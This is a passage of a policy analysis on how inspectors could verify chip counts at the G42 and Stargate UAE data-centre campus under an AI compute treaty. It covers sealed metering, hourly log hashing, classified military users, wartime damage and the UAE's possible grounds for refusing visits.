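Under paragraph 28 of Part II of the annex, the treaty body keeps, calibrates and approves its own equipment and protects it from tampering. Paragraph 30 lets inspectors ask to use a site's own equipment, so G42's records could already serve as a lead during a visit. The annex suggests that, to count as evidence in their own right, the records would have to come from sensors that the treaty body had tested and sealed. The system would also have to cover every declared chip in the halls concerned, and the UAE would have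 to guarantee by treaty that G42 could not switch it off.

To make tampering detectable without revealing its log, G42 could send the treaty body a hash of the log every hour. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single entry. If inspectors later asked for the log from March 3, they could recompute its hashes and compare them with the ones G42 had sent. A match would prove that nobody had changed the log since then, but not that it was accurate in the first place. Inspectors would still have to compare some entries with the chips in the racks.

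### The air base, the war and military users

The campus's reported location near Al Dhafra Air Base need not block an inspection. Inspectors could use a road that avoided the base, and their mandate would not include it. Electronic jammers could cause more difficulty. The redesigned data centers may have them for defense against drones, and they could disrupt the location-finding equipment that the annex allows inspectors to use to confirm that they are at the right site. Inspectors could still identify the site from landmarks on a map, which the annex also allows.

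Underground halls would be harder to find but might be easier to inspect. The likely mountain sites are in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, the northern and northeastern emirates where the UAE has mountain ranges, according to The Straits Times. A hall inside a mountain may have only one or two entrances wide enough for a rack, so a small team could watch all of them. But inspectors would need a full floor plan because they could not check the hall's size from outside.

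Even company-owned halls may have military users. Core42 and the UAE's Cyber Security Council have agreed to develop a cloud for Secret and Top-Secret government work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). It is not known whether any of that cloud will run on the campus. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, expects Stargate UAE to have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency to advanced AI models, so some government work could run in a hall with American operators.

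A treaty that exempted every hall with a military user would be easy to evade, because one classified customer could close a whole building to inspectors. The exemption should cover only the racks that do the classified work. Inspectors could still measure from outside how much electricity goes into the closed area. If the area drew 20 MW, it could run at most about 10,000 chips at 2 kW each, and the treaty body could add that number to the Emirati total as an upper estimate.

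The war is a more serious obstacle. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again in July 2026, after a ceasefire collapsed, according to Just Security. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the first attacks. The annex's general rules require a state to do "everything in its power" to keep inspectors safe, but they don't suspend the 12-hour deadline during a war. Damage would also make the chips harder to count, because an operator could report 5,000 of them as destroyed in an attack and move them elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore have to see the wreckage or its serial numbers.

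### The case for keeping inspectors out

The UAE could argue that an inspection report would help an enemy choose targets, because a plan of the substations, backup generators and cooling plant would show where a single missile could do the most damage. If Iran or one of its partners joined the treaty, that country's citizens might apply to become inspectors. American companies could add that inspectors in their data halls might steal a model or learn how to break into the network.

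Hiding the campus's location now protects little, because Iran has already published a map of the supposed site. The interior is still worth protecting, but inspectors could leave floor plans and photographs in a safe at the campus and take away only chip counts and serial numbers. The UAE could also reject individual inspectors in advance, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. It would probably have to reject Chinese nationals at G42's sites to be consistent with the company's own staffing rule. China would then have to accept inspectors from other countries, and it would probably demand that Americans be excluded too.

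Inspections could put models at risk, but the risk is manageable because inspectors can count chips without logging in to anything. Checking what the chips are running is riskier because it involves code and data, and an operator would have better grounds for refusing it.

Safety is the most persuasive reason for refusing a visit, and no form of managed access removes it. A treaty could let the UAE postpone an inspection during attacks, provided it recorded all equipment leaving the halls and set a new date as soon as the danger had passed. A 60-day delay would do limited harm to a chip count, because most of the chips would still be there afterward, but it would do far more harm to a limit on training. In that time, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations at the chips' rated speed, 13 times the reporting threshold that the US government proposed in 2024.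 Sealed metering and hourly hashing would have to continue during the delay, or inspectors could not reconstruct what the chips had done.
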